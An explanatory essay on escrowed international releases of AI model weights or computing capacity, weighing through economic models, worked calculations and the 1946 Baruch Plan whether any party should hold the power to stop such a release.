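# Irrevocable Release of Escrowed AI Capabilities and the Emergency Power to Stop It

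## What an escrowed release is and why stopping it is a problem

Something held in escrow stays outside its owner's sole control until agreed terms are met. In a house sale, for example, an agent often holds the buyer's money and pays the seller once the deed has changed hands. An escrowed AI release would do the same with a trained model, or with the computing capacity on which models run. A state or company that leads in AI would promise to share the model or capacity with others at a later date, and would deposit it beforehand so that the others need not rely on its goodwill when the date arrives. But AI models can turn out to be more dangerous than their makers expected, which raises the question of whether anyone should be able to stop the release. If someone can, the others again depend on that party's judgement, but otherwise a dangerous model would be released on schedule.

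### Why a leader would promise, and why others would doubt it

Few states can build the most advanced models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) reports that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run models), China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. It argues that states that cannot build such models will have to choose between depending on foreign systems and being weak without them.

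A leader has its own reasons to offer such states something. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider a United States so far ahead in AI that its adversaries fear for their survival and contemplate preventive war. They stress that it is uncertain whether AI could confer that much power, but the fear alone could raise the risk of war. States that feel shut out might also rush to train their own models. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, note that a leader could tie access to its AI to compliance with safety rules to draw other states into cooperation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a halt to dangerous AI development, and they include access to AI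 infrastructure among the inducements for other states.

In each of these bargains the restraint comes first and most of the reward comes later. Once one side has done its part, the other has less reason to do the same, a problem economists know well. Patell and Guest distinguish two ways AI makes it worse. The first is the power shift problem. A penalty that would deter a state today, such as a damaged reputation or forfeited money, may look trivial once AI has multiplied that state's wealth and strength. The second is the type shift problem. Governments change, the aims of the people in them change, and outsiders may expect those aims to turn aggressive as dominance comes within reach. Even a sincere promise made now is therefore weak evidence of what the leader will do in five years. Dennis and colleagues add that a powerful state could use the benefits it controls to coerce weaker ones.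 Access to the best models is already a matter of national security, in which most people outside Silicon Valley and a small part of Washington have little say, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or would leave one worse off. Escrow is meant to make going back impossible. The paper also warns that the power to make binding commitments can backfire by ruling out recourse when the stakes are high.

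### A running example

Suppose that in 2027 a leading state has a model well ahead of any other. A group of states agrees not to train models at that level for five years. In return, the leading state places a copy of its model with a body in a neutral country, and that body is to hand it to the group on 1 January 2032.

The leading state is the *depositor* and the states that hold back are the *beneficiaries*. The neutral body is the *custodian*. A group of key-holders could do the same job, with a fixed number having to act together to open the deposit. The date is the *release condition*. An *override* is any power to halt, delay or reverse the release after the parties have agreed its terms, whoever holds it and whatever the agreement calls it.

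Patell and Guest use "escrow" slightly differently. In their version, the United States would hand its own assets to a third party and get them back if it kept its promises, so the deposit serves as collateral. In the example here, the deposit is the payment itself. They point out that a state due to get its assets back on a fixed date could wait until then and misbehave afterward. The same problem arises here with the beneficiaries instead of the depositor, since they could keep their word until 2032, collect the model and start training the next day.

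A date is only one kind of release condition. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a related question with similar possible answers, which is when states should relax limits on AI development. He rates a fixed time limit high on verifiability, since nobody can dispute whether the date has passed, and low on accuracy, since the date does not depend on whether AI has become safe. Conditions that track progress in safety and preparedness, perhaps through a council of experts, rate high on accuracy and lower on verifiability. He also expects some interested parties to try to bring the condition about regardless of its purpose, and others to try to block it.

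Five years is a long time for a model to keep its value. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best models that anyone can download trail the leading proprietary ones by only several months, and Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months. At that pace, a 2027 model would be obsolete by 2032, and withholding it would protect nobody. So the example has to assume that the agreement binds everyone able to train at that level, and that nobody publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. The parties could instead require the depositor to replace the deposit every year with its newest model, but each renewal would then be a new promise, and the beneficiaries would again depend on the depositor's goodwill.

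### What nobody can call back

The deposit in the example consists of *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. A large model has hundreds of billions to trillions of them, and an automated training process sets their values. Scher and colleagues stress that this leaves the model's inner workings largely opaque, so nobody can say with certainty how it will behave in situations unlike its training. The weights are data, so anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, retrain it for new purposes and strip out its safeguards.

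The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the evidence, calls the publication of weights irreversible because nobody can recall copies that others have downloaded. An escrowed release is narrower, since the model goes to named governments, which may guard it well. But the depositor still cannot take back a copy from any of them, and it is hard to check a government's claim to have deleted one. Because the release cannot be undone, any safety test before it must meet a higher standard. The Singapore Consensus holds that a worst-case assessment of downloadable models has to cover what they become after malicious retraining, and adds that nobody yet has a rigorous way to estimate this.

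With other forms of access, someone can still cut users off. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes that allied states train a model jointly, describes two ways to share the result. Users could send requests to a model on the project's own machines, or the project could transfer the model to a licensed body in each country, which would then serve users there. Whoever runs the machines in the hosted arrangement can refuse requests at short notice, whereas after a transfer every country has its own copy.

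A release of chips may or may not be revocable, depending on the hardware. A state that owns chips can normally use them as it likes, but Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe hardware that works only while it holds a valid licence. If another party issues the licences, a state that leaves the agreement can lose the use of chips in its own building. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, go further and propose chips with a built-in processor that enforces rules the parties can later update. They concede that a deliberate flaw in the licence mechanism could let one bloc restrict another's chips in unexpected ways. Chips with these controls are worth less to a beneficiary than chips without them, so it will value the promise of them less.

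### The dilemma as an argument

1. The beneficiaries will hold back only if they can count on the release, whatever anyone comes to think of it later.
2. If anyone holds an override, the release depends on what that holder thinks of it at the time.
3. Between signing and release, the model may prove so dangerous that handing it over would do more harm than breaking the promise.
4. If nobody holds an override, the handover goes ahead even then.
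5. Nobody can undo a handover.

An escrow with an override fails to secure the restraint it was created for, but without an override, it may be impossible to recall a dangerous model.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise, and four positions differ over which one. Those who want a release that nobody can stop reject premise 3, either because they think the parties can screen the model before depositing it or because they think a broken promise, with the race or war that might follow, would be worse than the release. Those who would keep a full power to stop or withdraw reject premise 1, because states do not need certainty before they cooperate. The treaties that Finke surveys, from nuclear arms control to the ozone layer, all give their parties some way out, and states joined them anyway. Patell and Guest make a related point about restraint,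 that merely raising an adversary's confidence may be enough.

The third position rejects premise 2. Its defenders grant that an unrestricted override would leave the beneficiaries at someone's mercy, but think that a narrow power gives any one party little room to impose its wishes if it lapses after a set time and several parties with opposed interests must use it together. The fourth rejects premise 5 by having the parties deliver hosted access or licensed chips instead of weights. This makes the handover reversible, but somebody then holds an override for as long as the access lasts, so the worry in premise 2 remains for that whole time.

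Premise 4 looks like the easiest to escape, but writing safety into the release condition still leaves someone with an override. If the custodian must hand over the model on 1 January 2032 unless it is unsafe, some person or body has to decide whether it is unsafe, and can stop the release by deciding that it is. Finke sees the same problem with expert councils, whose view of the risks a state may come to reject. A condition that a computer could check by itself would need no judge, but it would require trusting whoever designed the check five years earlier.

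### Three moments at which a stop may come

The consequences of using the override depend heavily on when it happens. Suppose first that it is 2029 and the depositor, which has been running the same model all along, reports that it can help design a pathogen. The deposit is still locked. If the release is stopped now, the beneficiaries lose the two years in which they held back from training, but they can start again. The depositor has by far the most experience with the model and also the most to gain from keeping it to itself, so the beneficiaries will wonder whether the report is true.

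Suppose the report arrives on 2 January 2032. The release condition has been met, but the custodian has not yet delivered the deposit. If software releases it automatically, this stage may last seconds. If several key-holders must combine their parts of a key, it may last weeks, and any holder whose part is indispensable can stop the release by doing nothing. Harack and colleagues observe that when the rule for chip licences requires consensus, every key-holder implicitly has a veto. Stopping the release at this stage is an open breach unless the agreement provides for it, because the beneficiaries have done everything they promised. If the deposit consists of model weights, this is also the last chance to stop the release.

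By March 2032 the beneficiaries have the model. If they hold the weights, there is nothing left to stop, and the depositor can only persuade or threaten the governments that now have copies. If they have hosted access or licensed chips, the switch still works, and it matters who controls it. Control depends a good deal on location because, as Harack and colleagues note, a host state can always seize a facility on its territory by force. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States house many of its chips abroad and work on them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its word.

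### What exists so far

As of October 2026, no state or company is known to have placed a model or computing capacity in this kind of escrow. Patell and Guest list escrow among their speculative mechanisms and judge it far outside what national security officials would currently consider. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their proposed agreement does not yet exist.

The closest thing to a design for escrowing the weights themselves is in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought. It proposes that a coalition led by the United States build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The project would encrypt the weights and distribute the parts among the founding states, and two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model.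 With the nine founders that the note suggests, any four could keep the weights locked. Leaders of all the founding states would also have access to kill switches in the data centres. The proposal sets no release date and promises the weights to nobody, so it locks them jointly but lacks the beneficiary that an escrow would have. Outsiders who stop training frontier models would get restricted access over a network and a share of the equity. The author calls the note a work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong.

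The hardware is no further along. Aarne and Petrie think that existing commercial security designs would often be too weak for high-stakes use between rival states. Harack and colleagues believe that work on a neutral data centre, which both sides could inspect, might start at once, but they name security problems that have no publicly known robust solution. Evidence on the dilemma therefore has to come from proposals, formal models, and arrangements in other fields where one party held something for another, whether or not anyone could stop the handover.

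## The case for a release that nobody can stop

By December 2031 the beneficiaries in the example have held back from training for nearly five years. That restraint can't be undone, and the depositor would lose its lead by handing over the model. So if it holds an override, the best time to use it is just after it has received everything it bargained for. The beneficiaries can work this out in 2027, before they agree to anything. On this view, an override does most of its damage by keeping states from joining, even if nobody ever uses it.

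### A promise that is best to make and not best to keep

Economists call the problem time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrated it with a flood plain. Suppose a government doesn't want houses built there, but would build dams to protect any that were. People would build elsewhere if they believed the government would refuse to build the dams. But they know it will protect the houses once they exist, so they build there, and the army's engineers then build the dams. The government acts sensibly at every step and still ends up with the result it wanted to avoid.

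Patents, the other example, are closer to escrow. Once an invention exists, the public does best if everyone may copy it, so a government that decided only then would never protect an inventor. Few people would spend money on inventing if they expected this. Governments therefore fix a term of protection in advance, and accept that it will be too long for some inventions and too short for others. The escrow's beneficiaries are in the inventor's position, and their restraint corresponds to the inventor's investment.

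Kydland and Prescott state the problem for two periods. Let x₁ and x₂ be what people do in each period, π₂ the policy that the government follows in the second, and S the measure of how well things turn out for everyone. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how people's decisions respond to policy. A government that waits until the second period and then does its best chooses π₂ so that

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

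A government that could bind itself at the start would choose π₂ so that

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ + ∂X₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁] = 0

The added term is the effect of the later policy on what people do beforehand, multiplied by the value of that earlier behaviour. A government that waits to set the policy leaves this term out, because by then the earlier behaviour is past. Waiting does no harm only if one of the two factors is zero. An override of the escrow is therefore harmless if the beneficiaries would hold back regardless of what they expected to happen in 2032, or if their holding back is worth nothing.

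The problem arises even when everyone acts in good faith. Kydland and Prescott assume that everyone shares the same objective and that the government understands the effects of its actions, and they still find it. Suppose a conscientious official in the neutral country held the override and cared only about the common good. In 2032 that official would weigh the benefits of the release against its dangers, but would give no weight to the restraint, which would already be over. The official would therefore stop some doubtful releases that everyone, including the official, would have wanted to go ahead when the states were deciding whether to sign.

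The depositor is a worse case, because it also gains from delay. Outsiders have no good way to check a danger it cites, since the surest check would be to examine the model freely, and stopping the release prevents that. A model valuable enough to bargain over can probably do something alarming, so a depositor that wants a reason to stop will find one without having to lie. Because it would report a danger whether or not the danger was serious, the beneficiaries learn very little from its report.

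An override clause also reduces the reputational damage from blocking a release, because the depositor would be exercising a right the beneficiaries had agreed to instead of publicly breaking its word. Patell and Guest's worry that reputational penalties may look trivial to a state enriched by AI applies even more strongly if the agreement has already excused blocking the release.

### How many false stops a beneficiary would accept

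A small calculation shows how much this matters. All the numbers are illustrative. Say that joining costs a beneficiary 40, because it gives up training its own models. A safe release is worth 100 to it and a dangerous one nothing. The chance that the model is dangerous is 0.1. Write f for the rate of false stops, meaning the share of safe releases that the holder of the override would stop. The beneficiary joins only if

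0.9 × (1 − f) × 100 ≥ 40

which holds as long as f is no more than about 0.56. More generally, if C is the cost of joining, V the value of a safe release and p the chance of danger, the highest tolerable rate is 1 − C/((1 − p)V).

A beneficiary with these numbers would accept losing half of all safe releases. That counts against the simplest version of the argument, that any override drives states away. The damage comes from an unlimited override. A depositor that is free to stop releases whenever it likes, and gains from stopping them, might push f to 1. The beneficiary would then pay 40 for nothing, so it refuses the deal.

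The beneficiary's tolerance for false stops also shrinks quickly as it gives up more by joining. If it gives up 60, it accepts a false-stop rate of at most 0.33, and if it gives up 80, only 0.11. States with a real chance of building a competitive model give up the most by holding back, so they would tolerate the fewest false stops, and they are also the states whose restraint a leader most wants to secure.

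The example favours the unstoppable release by assuming that a dangerous release is worth nothing to the beneficiary, when it might do the beneficiary serious harm. With no override, the expected value of joining is 90 minus a tenth of that harm. If the harm is above 500, the expected value falls below 40, and the beneficiary would refuse an escrow that nobody could stop. Whether an override attracts or repels beneficiaries therefore depends on how bad they think a dangerous release could be and whether they trust anyone to recognise one.

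Defenders of the unstoppable release can accept that some dangerous models would get out and still think the agreement worthwhile. If states would refuse to join an agreement with an unrestricted override, the alternative to an unstoppable release is no agreement. Each state would then train its own model as fast as it could, and no outsider would hold an override over those models either. This argument is stronger the sooner the excluded states could build the model themselves. Refusing the model to states that are a year behind delays them by a year, whereas releasing it to states that could never build it creates a danger that would not otherwise exist.

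### Who would have set the pace in 1946

The United States made a promise of this kind in 1946, when it alone had atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activity. The United States would give up its bombs in stages as the system took shape. Until then it would keep the bombs itself, with nothing held in escrow, so the other states would have had only its promise to rely on.

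Baruch had reworked a plan by a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive's text) said that the order and timing of the steps might decide whether other nations accepted the controls at all, and it left the schedule to negotiation. It also pointed out that the plants and stockpiles would remain in the United States throughout the transition, so if the plan broke down halfway, the country would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". The committee meant this to reassure Americans, but Soviet officials had good reason to find it alarming.

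Baruch presented his version on 14 June. According to Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he promised that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the existing ones once an adequate system of control had been "agreed upon and put into effective operation". Baruch did not name anyone to judge whether the system was adequate and effective. He said the authority's charter could fix the stages or set out some means of moving from one to the next.

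By December he had an answer. In *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov* (1946), Gromyko sent Moscow the text that Baruch had submitted on 5 December. The surviving English is a translation back from the Russian, but it is clear that the UN Atomic Energy Commission would supervise the transition and determine when a stage was complete. A 1946 press summary in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* gives the same account. On paper, then, the United States would not have controlled the timing. But the Commission's twelve members took all decisions by majority, according to its *Report to the Security Council* (1946). When they voted on the report that contained Baruch's proposals, ten were in favour and only the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Moscow could expect to lose any vote on whether a stage was complete.

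The United States would also have had an unwritten power to stop the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that the plan began with a survey of Soviet raw materials, while the Americans gave up little in the early stages and could abandon the process without losing much. They call this a "hidden U.S. veto". The Commission could declare a stage complete, but it had no means of moving a bomb out of an American depot. Meanwhile, Baruch insisted that no state should be able to use its Security Council veto to shield a violator from punishment.

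The Soviets objected that talks could not be fair while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce others, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, called the plan a device for preserving that monopoly. The counterproposal, which Andrei Gromyko presented five days after Baruch's speech, replaced the stages with a deadline, under which the parties would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of the treaty's entry into force. Nobody would have to judge whether a stage was complete, but the United States would have to disarm before anyone had seen the controls work. Each government's plan required the other to take the risk first, and Zaidi and Dafoe describe the Soviet plan as completely unacceptable to Washington.

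The timetable probably did not decide the outcome. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) reports that Stalin, who was close to having a bomb of his own, would not accept a plan that might lock in the American advantage even briefly, which fits the argument for automatic release. But he had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it, and they think that by the middle of 1946 the American government was negotiating only for propaganda. An automatic release might well have failed too. The episode is better evidence that a state promised something in stages looks at who holds it in the meantime, whatever the voting rules.

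### Writing the condition years ahead

The main objection to this view is that if nobody may intervene in 2032, the people who sign in 2027 have to settle in advance when a release should happen. Kydland and Prescott allow for uncertainty by letting the plan depend on whatever people can observe later, so the ideal escrow would release a safe model and keep a dangerous one locked, under terms fixed from the start. But nobody knows how to observe safety in a way that all parties would accept.

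Finke's comparison of conditions, which he made for agreements that limit AI development, carries over well to escrow. He uses four criteria. Accuracy is how well a condition captures whether the parties have dealt with the risks, even when someone tries to manipulate it. Verifiability is how plainly everyone can see that the condition holds. A condition preserves sovereignty to the extent that it leaves states free to act on their own changing judgement, and it has precedent if states have used it successfully before. Finke rates seven types of condition:

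| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Absence of AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| No condition for ending the limits | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
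| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Conditions that the parties write later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

No type scores high on both accuracy and verifiability. An unstoppable release needs verifiability most, because nobody will be there to settle a dispute. It also cannot use some of these types. A right to withdraw after extraordinary events is effectively an override. Conditions that the parties write later, which Finke recommends after a fixed period, need a new agreement, so any state whose consent is necessary could block the release by refusing.

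In these terms, Baruch's condition was more accurate than Gromyko's in 1946 but less verifiable. Finke ranks accuracy first, sovereignty second and verifiability third, but he assumes that states fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. A beneficiary that fears the depositor more than it fears the model would reverse that order.

A precise condition can still be badly wrong. Finke describes an experiment in which Zou and colleagues paid testers to make an AI system produce harmful output. After 3,000 hours of testing, no tester had succeeded on all ten test cases, though many had succeeded on some. When the team opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If an escrow agreement had required the model's release when no tester could succeed on all ten cases in 3,000 hours, the custodian would have had to hand it over.

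Conditions also invite the manipulation that Finke expects from interested parties. If the condition is an absence of incidents, someone who wants the restrictions to last can cause one. If it is a global project that a particular state must join, that state can prolong the restrictions by staying out. In an escrow, the depositor could use either kind of condition to block the release without any override, by letting an accident happen or declining to join. The beneficiaries are tempted instead to meet the letter of a test without reducing the danger.

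A calendar date is much harder to manipulate, so the purest version of the view relies on one. The custodian could be a body with no discretion, or the parties could use a time-lock, which is encryption that nobody can open before a set time. But a model that turned out in 2029 to be good at designing pathogens would still be released on schedule.

### Smaller deposits and earlier doubts

The best reply is that the parties can be cautious about what they deposit. In the example, the beneficiary would accept a false-stop rate of 0.56 from an escrow with an override. An escrow without one has no false stops, so the parties can give up some of the deposit's value instead. With the chance of danger still at 0.1, the beneficiary would join for any deposit worth at least 44.4. If a narrower deposit also cuts the chance of danger to 0.02, a value of 40.8 is enough. Instead of the most capable model,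 the parties could deposit an older one, or one trained without data on pathogens. The depositor would lose less by handing over such a model, and it would do less harm if it proved dangerous.

A less capable model would be enough for many states. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, argues that adapting open models to a country's languages, laws, farming and health care gives most of the developmental value at a fraction of the cost of training from scratch. Rivals that fear military inferiority would be harder to satisfy, because they want the capabilities that a cautious depositor would leave out. So the reply works better for poor states that want useful tools than for the near competitors whose restraint matters most to safety.

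Setting a later release date is a weaker remedy than it seems. A longer wait gives people more time to discover that the model is dangerous, but if nobody can stop the release, they can only prepare for it, for instance by repairing software that the model could attack. The model also loses value during the wait. If its value falls by 15 percent a year and the chance of danger stays at 0.1, the beneficiary can expect about 47 after a four-year delay and just under 40, the cost of joining, after five years.

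It would be better to wait before the deposit. The depositor could lock up a model that it and others had already used for two or three years, and the beneficiaries would start to hold back only when the lock closed. If the depositor had doubts, it could raise them and offer a different model before the beneficiaries had given anything up. This would avoid Kydland and Prescott's problem, which arises when someone decides after others have committed themselves. It is probably the strongest form of the case, but it doesn't address dangers that nobody finds in those first years, and the beneficiaries would be holding back in exchange for a model that was already old when they signed.

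### Who holds the view

Nobody appears to have explicitly proposed an escrow that would release a frontier model regardless of what anyone learned about it before the release. Patell and Guest propose the closest mechanism, but their deposit is collateral. Support for the underlying concern comes mostly from writers on states that depend on foreign technology, and they ask for something less absolute.

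In a paper published by the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, Stauffacher says he thinks most countries will reject binding rules on extreme AI risks unless the same bargain gives them access to AI. He cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons accepted restrictions and the others promised to share peaceful technology. Many in the Global South think that promise went largely unkept, so he argues that access to AI has to be "real, funded, and early, rather than a promissory note". He also reports that strikes on data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in uninvolved neighbouring countries. A state that relies on hosted access can therefore lose it because of a war between other countries, without anyone deciding to cut it off. But Stauffacher proposes open models and regional computing centres, which states could have now.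 He does not ask for a guaranteed release later, and early access would make one less necessary.

Publishing a model's weights is the nearest thing in practice to a release that nobody can stop, and Gomes (2026), a government adviser in Brazil's Federal District, makes the case for it in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. He cites a count by Lehdonvirta and colleagues that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the specialised chips that AI needs. Elsewhere, he argues, a model that people can download and run on ordinary servers is one of the few ways to have any AI capacity of their own. He argues that restricting such models deepens these countries' dependence and pushes users towards channels that nobody monitors.

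Gomes grants that the weights cannot give a country independence without also letting anyone remove the safeguards. He would let the weights circulate and put the controls into the chips, which could record what people train on them and limit the computing power available for unverified uses. No one could take the model back from a country that had it, but whoever wrote the rules for the chips would have a say in how that country could use it.

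## The case for keeping the power to stop or withdraw

Gomes accepts that nobody can recall released weights, but others treat this as a reason never to promise an unstoppable handover. They would let somebody stop the release until the last moment, and some would hand over only what somebody could later withdraw. They reason that a custodian that wrongly holds the model back in January 2032 can still deliver it in March, but cannot undo a wrongful delivery.

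### What waiting is worth

In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and separately Claude Henry explained why this kind of flexibility has a value of its own. A planner might have to choose between building on a stretch of wilderness now and waiting, before anyone knows how much people will come to value it wild. Building now can't be undone if the land turns out to be precious, but a planner who waits can still build later if nobody turns out to care. A planner who compares only today's average estimates of the costs and benefits misses this extra value of waiting, which economists call quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only when the outcome is uncertain, the act is irreversible and there is a chance to learn more.

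The effect can be large even when an immediate release looks worthwhile. In the earlier illustrative figures, a safe release is worth 100 and the chance of danger is 0.1. Suppose that a dangerous release does harm of 500. Releasing today is then worth 90 − 50 = 40 on average, so an ordinary cost-benefit test would approve it. Now suppose that a year's delay reduces the benefit by 15 percent, but that by the end of the year everyone will know whether the model is dangerous. The parties would then release only a safe model, so waiting would be worth 0.85 × 90 = 76.5 on average. If they learned nothing during the year, waiting would be worth only 0.85 × 90 − 50 = 26.5, and releasing at once would be better. The difference of 50 between 76.5 and 26.5 is the quasi-option value.

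The argument depends on how much the parties would learn while the model stayed locked. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not anyone built on the land. That is partly true of an escrow, because the depositor keeps running the model and testers can keep probing it. But some dangers may appear only when many people use a model in ways that no tester thought of. The parties cannot learn about those by waiting, and the benefit of release shrinks in the meantime. A limited release that can be ended would do better, because the parties would learn from it and could still stop. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the standard conclusions change when development can go ahead by degrees, as access to a model can.

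Arrow and Fisher's planner weighs everyone's gains and losses, but a company that times its own releases does not. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models the pattern of AI releases as what a firm would do if it treated each release as an option to use at the best moment for the firm. That pattern consists of long quiet spells, bursts of patches that are easy to reverse, and rare moves that are harder to reverse. A depositor with an override would hold the same kind of option, and the beneficiaries would bear most of the losses from its waiting.

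A stop can also be irreversible. If the beneficiaries respond by racing to train their own models, nobody can restore the agreement as it was. Supporters of a full power to stop must therefore believe that cooperation would recover from a wrongful stop more easily than the world would recover from a wrongful release. That is plausible for a model that can help design a pathogen, but much less so for one whose main danger is that it would make the depositor's rivals richer.

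### Refusing to promise a release regardless of risk

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply this caution to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on national security. They agree that publishing model weights has clear benefits, but they call it irresponsible to publish a model that can help create weapons of mass destruction. For any model under suspicion, they want thorough testing and an independent evaluation rather than "a precommitment to release open-weight models, regardless of the risks".

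They point out that a published model is easy to retrain and strip of its safeguards, that nobody can monitor how people use it, and that later improvements can give it abilities that did not show in tests before its release. The last point matters most for escrow, because the parties would settle the terms five years ahead. Weights that passed every test in 2027 might be able to do more with the better tools and methods of 2032.

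Their position only partly applies to an escrow that delivers a model to named governments. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that several responsible states hold such models, as a middle course between publication and monopoly by one state. They also think that publication may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, since terrorists are much more likely than states to make bioweapons. So they might accept a handover to a few careful governments. But each copy is another place from which the weights can leak, so a handover to ten governments could easily end in publication. If each government had a 2 percent chance per year of losing control of its copy, the chance that at least one would do so within five years would be about 64 percent.

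*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, reaches a similar conclusion about published weights. It would let developers open a model only if credible evidence shows that they can mitigate its risks, with more openness for models shown to be safer. The report also notes that even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while adapting it, and that standard tests often do not detect this.

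This rule is stricter than an override, because the model would stay locked until someone had demonstrated its safety. Since there is no accepted way to do that, the rule could hold back most safe models along with the dangerous ones, and a beneficiary would have little reason to pay for a promise on those terms.

### When an override pays

How strict to be depends on how much harm a dangerous release would do and how well the override works. As before, p is the chance of danger and f the rate of false stops. Let B be the benefit of releasing a safe model, L the harm from releasing a dangerous one, and d the share of dangerous releases that the override would catch. An unstoppable release is then worth

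(1 − p)B − pL

and a release with an override is worth

(1 − p)(1 − f)B − p(1 − d)L

Take p = 0.1, B = 100 and L = 2,000. The unstoppable release is worth 90 − 200 = −110. An override with d = 0.8 and f = 0.1 gives 81 − 40 = +41. Subtracting one formula from the other shows that the override pays whenever

p·d·L > (1 − p)·f·B

The left side is the harm that the override prevents, and the right side is the benefit that it wrongly withholds. Here they are 160 and 9. The result is sensitive to L, as the same calculation shows for four levels of harm:

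| Harm L | Unstoppable release | Release with an override |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 79 |
| 500 | 40 | 71 |
| 2,000 | −110 | 41 |
| 5,000 | −410 | −19 |

When a dangerous release would do no more harm than a safe one does good, the override is a small net loss. At L = 500 it is worth having only if f, the rate of false stops, is below about 0.44, because it prevents an expected harm of 0.1 × 0.8 × 500 = 40 while false stops lose 90f. Above L = 1,125 the override is better than an unstoppable release whatever its rate of false stops. It can still be worse than releasing nothing, which is worth 0 on this scale and is the best of the three options at L = 5,000. At L = 2,000 and f = 0.1, the override must catch about 60 percent of dangers for the escrow to be better than keeping the model locked for good. If it caught only half, the escrow would be worth −19.

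At L = 2,000, catching one more in every hundred dangerous models gains 2, and stopping one more in every hundred safe models loses 0.9. An honest holder should therefore probably accept about two extra percentage points of false stops for each extra point of dangers caught. The greater the possible harm, the more readily a conscientious holder would stop a release, and the more likely it is that false stops become so frequent that the beneficiaries no longer gain from joining.

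This calculation leaves out the restraint that the promise of a release is meant to secure. Call its value to everyone R. If the beneficiaries would sign either way, R adds equally to both options, and the override is still the better option at L = 2,000. If they would sign only for an unstoppable release, the choice is between R − 110 and no agreement, so R has to exceed 110, which is more than the value of a safe release of the model itself. The restraint could be worth that much in a rivalry that might end in war. But the depositor also has to sign, and a government that believed these numbers would struggle to justify promising to go through with the release whatever it learned.

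L must also count only the harm that a stop would prevent. In the model in Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), withholding an AI system delays only people who have no substitute for it. They might develop or steal one, buy access through an intermediary or download a foreign model. Commey treats the time this takes as random, with a constant rate λ, so the chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). In Commey's illustrative baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, who find a substitute after about a year on average.

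Applied to the escrow, that rate would leave less than a 1 percent chance that such adversaries still lacked an equivalent after five years. The harm that a stop could prevent would fall from 2,000 to about 17, the left side of the rule would fall to 1.4, and the override would not be worth keeping. If the agreement restrained training enough to cut the rate to 0.1, the preventable harm would still be about 1,200 and the override would clearly be worth keeping. These figures cover only harm by capable adversaries. Commey expects that opportunists, who have almost no substitutes, would gain nearly the full capability from a public release, so stopping the release would still hold them back.

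### Handing over only what someone can take back

An override of the handover is useless against a danger that comes to light afterwards. Parties who expect to go on learning after 2032 have a reason to choose a kind of access that somebody can withdraw. The options differ in how fast a withdrawal works and in what it leaves behind:

| What the beneficiary receives | What withdrawal does | How fast it works | What the beneficiary can still do |
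|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The host refuses its requests, or refuses one kind of request | Within minutes of the decision | Use everything it has already made with the model, and train an imitation on saved answers |
| Weights sealed inside approved chips | The key-holders refuse to renew the key | When the current key expires | Keep an encrypted file that it cannot run without breaking the hardware |
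| Chips that need renewed licences | The issuer refuses the next licence, and the chips stop or slow down | When the current licence runs out | Use any unlicensed chips it has |
| Plain weights | Ends legal permission, updates and support | No practical effect on the copy | Run, copy and retrain the model indefinitely |

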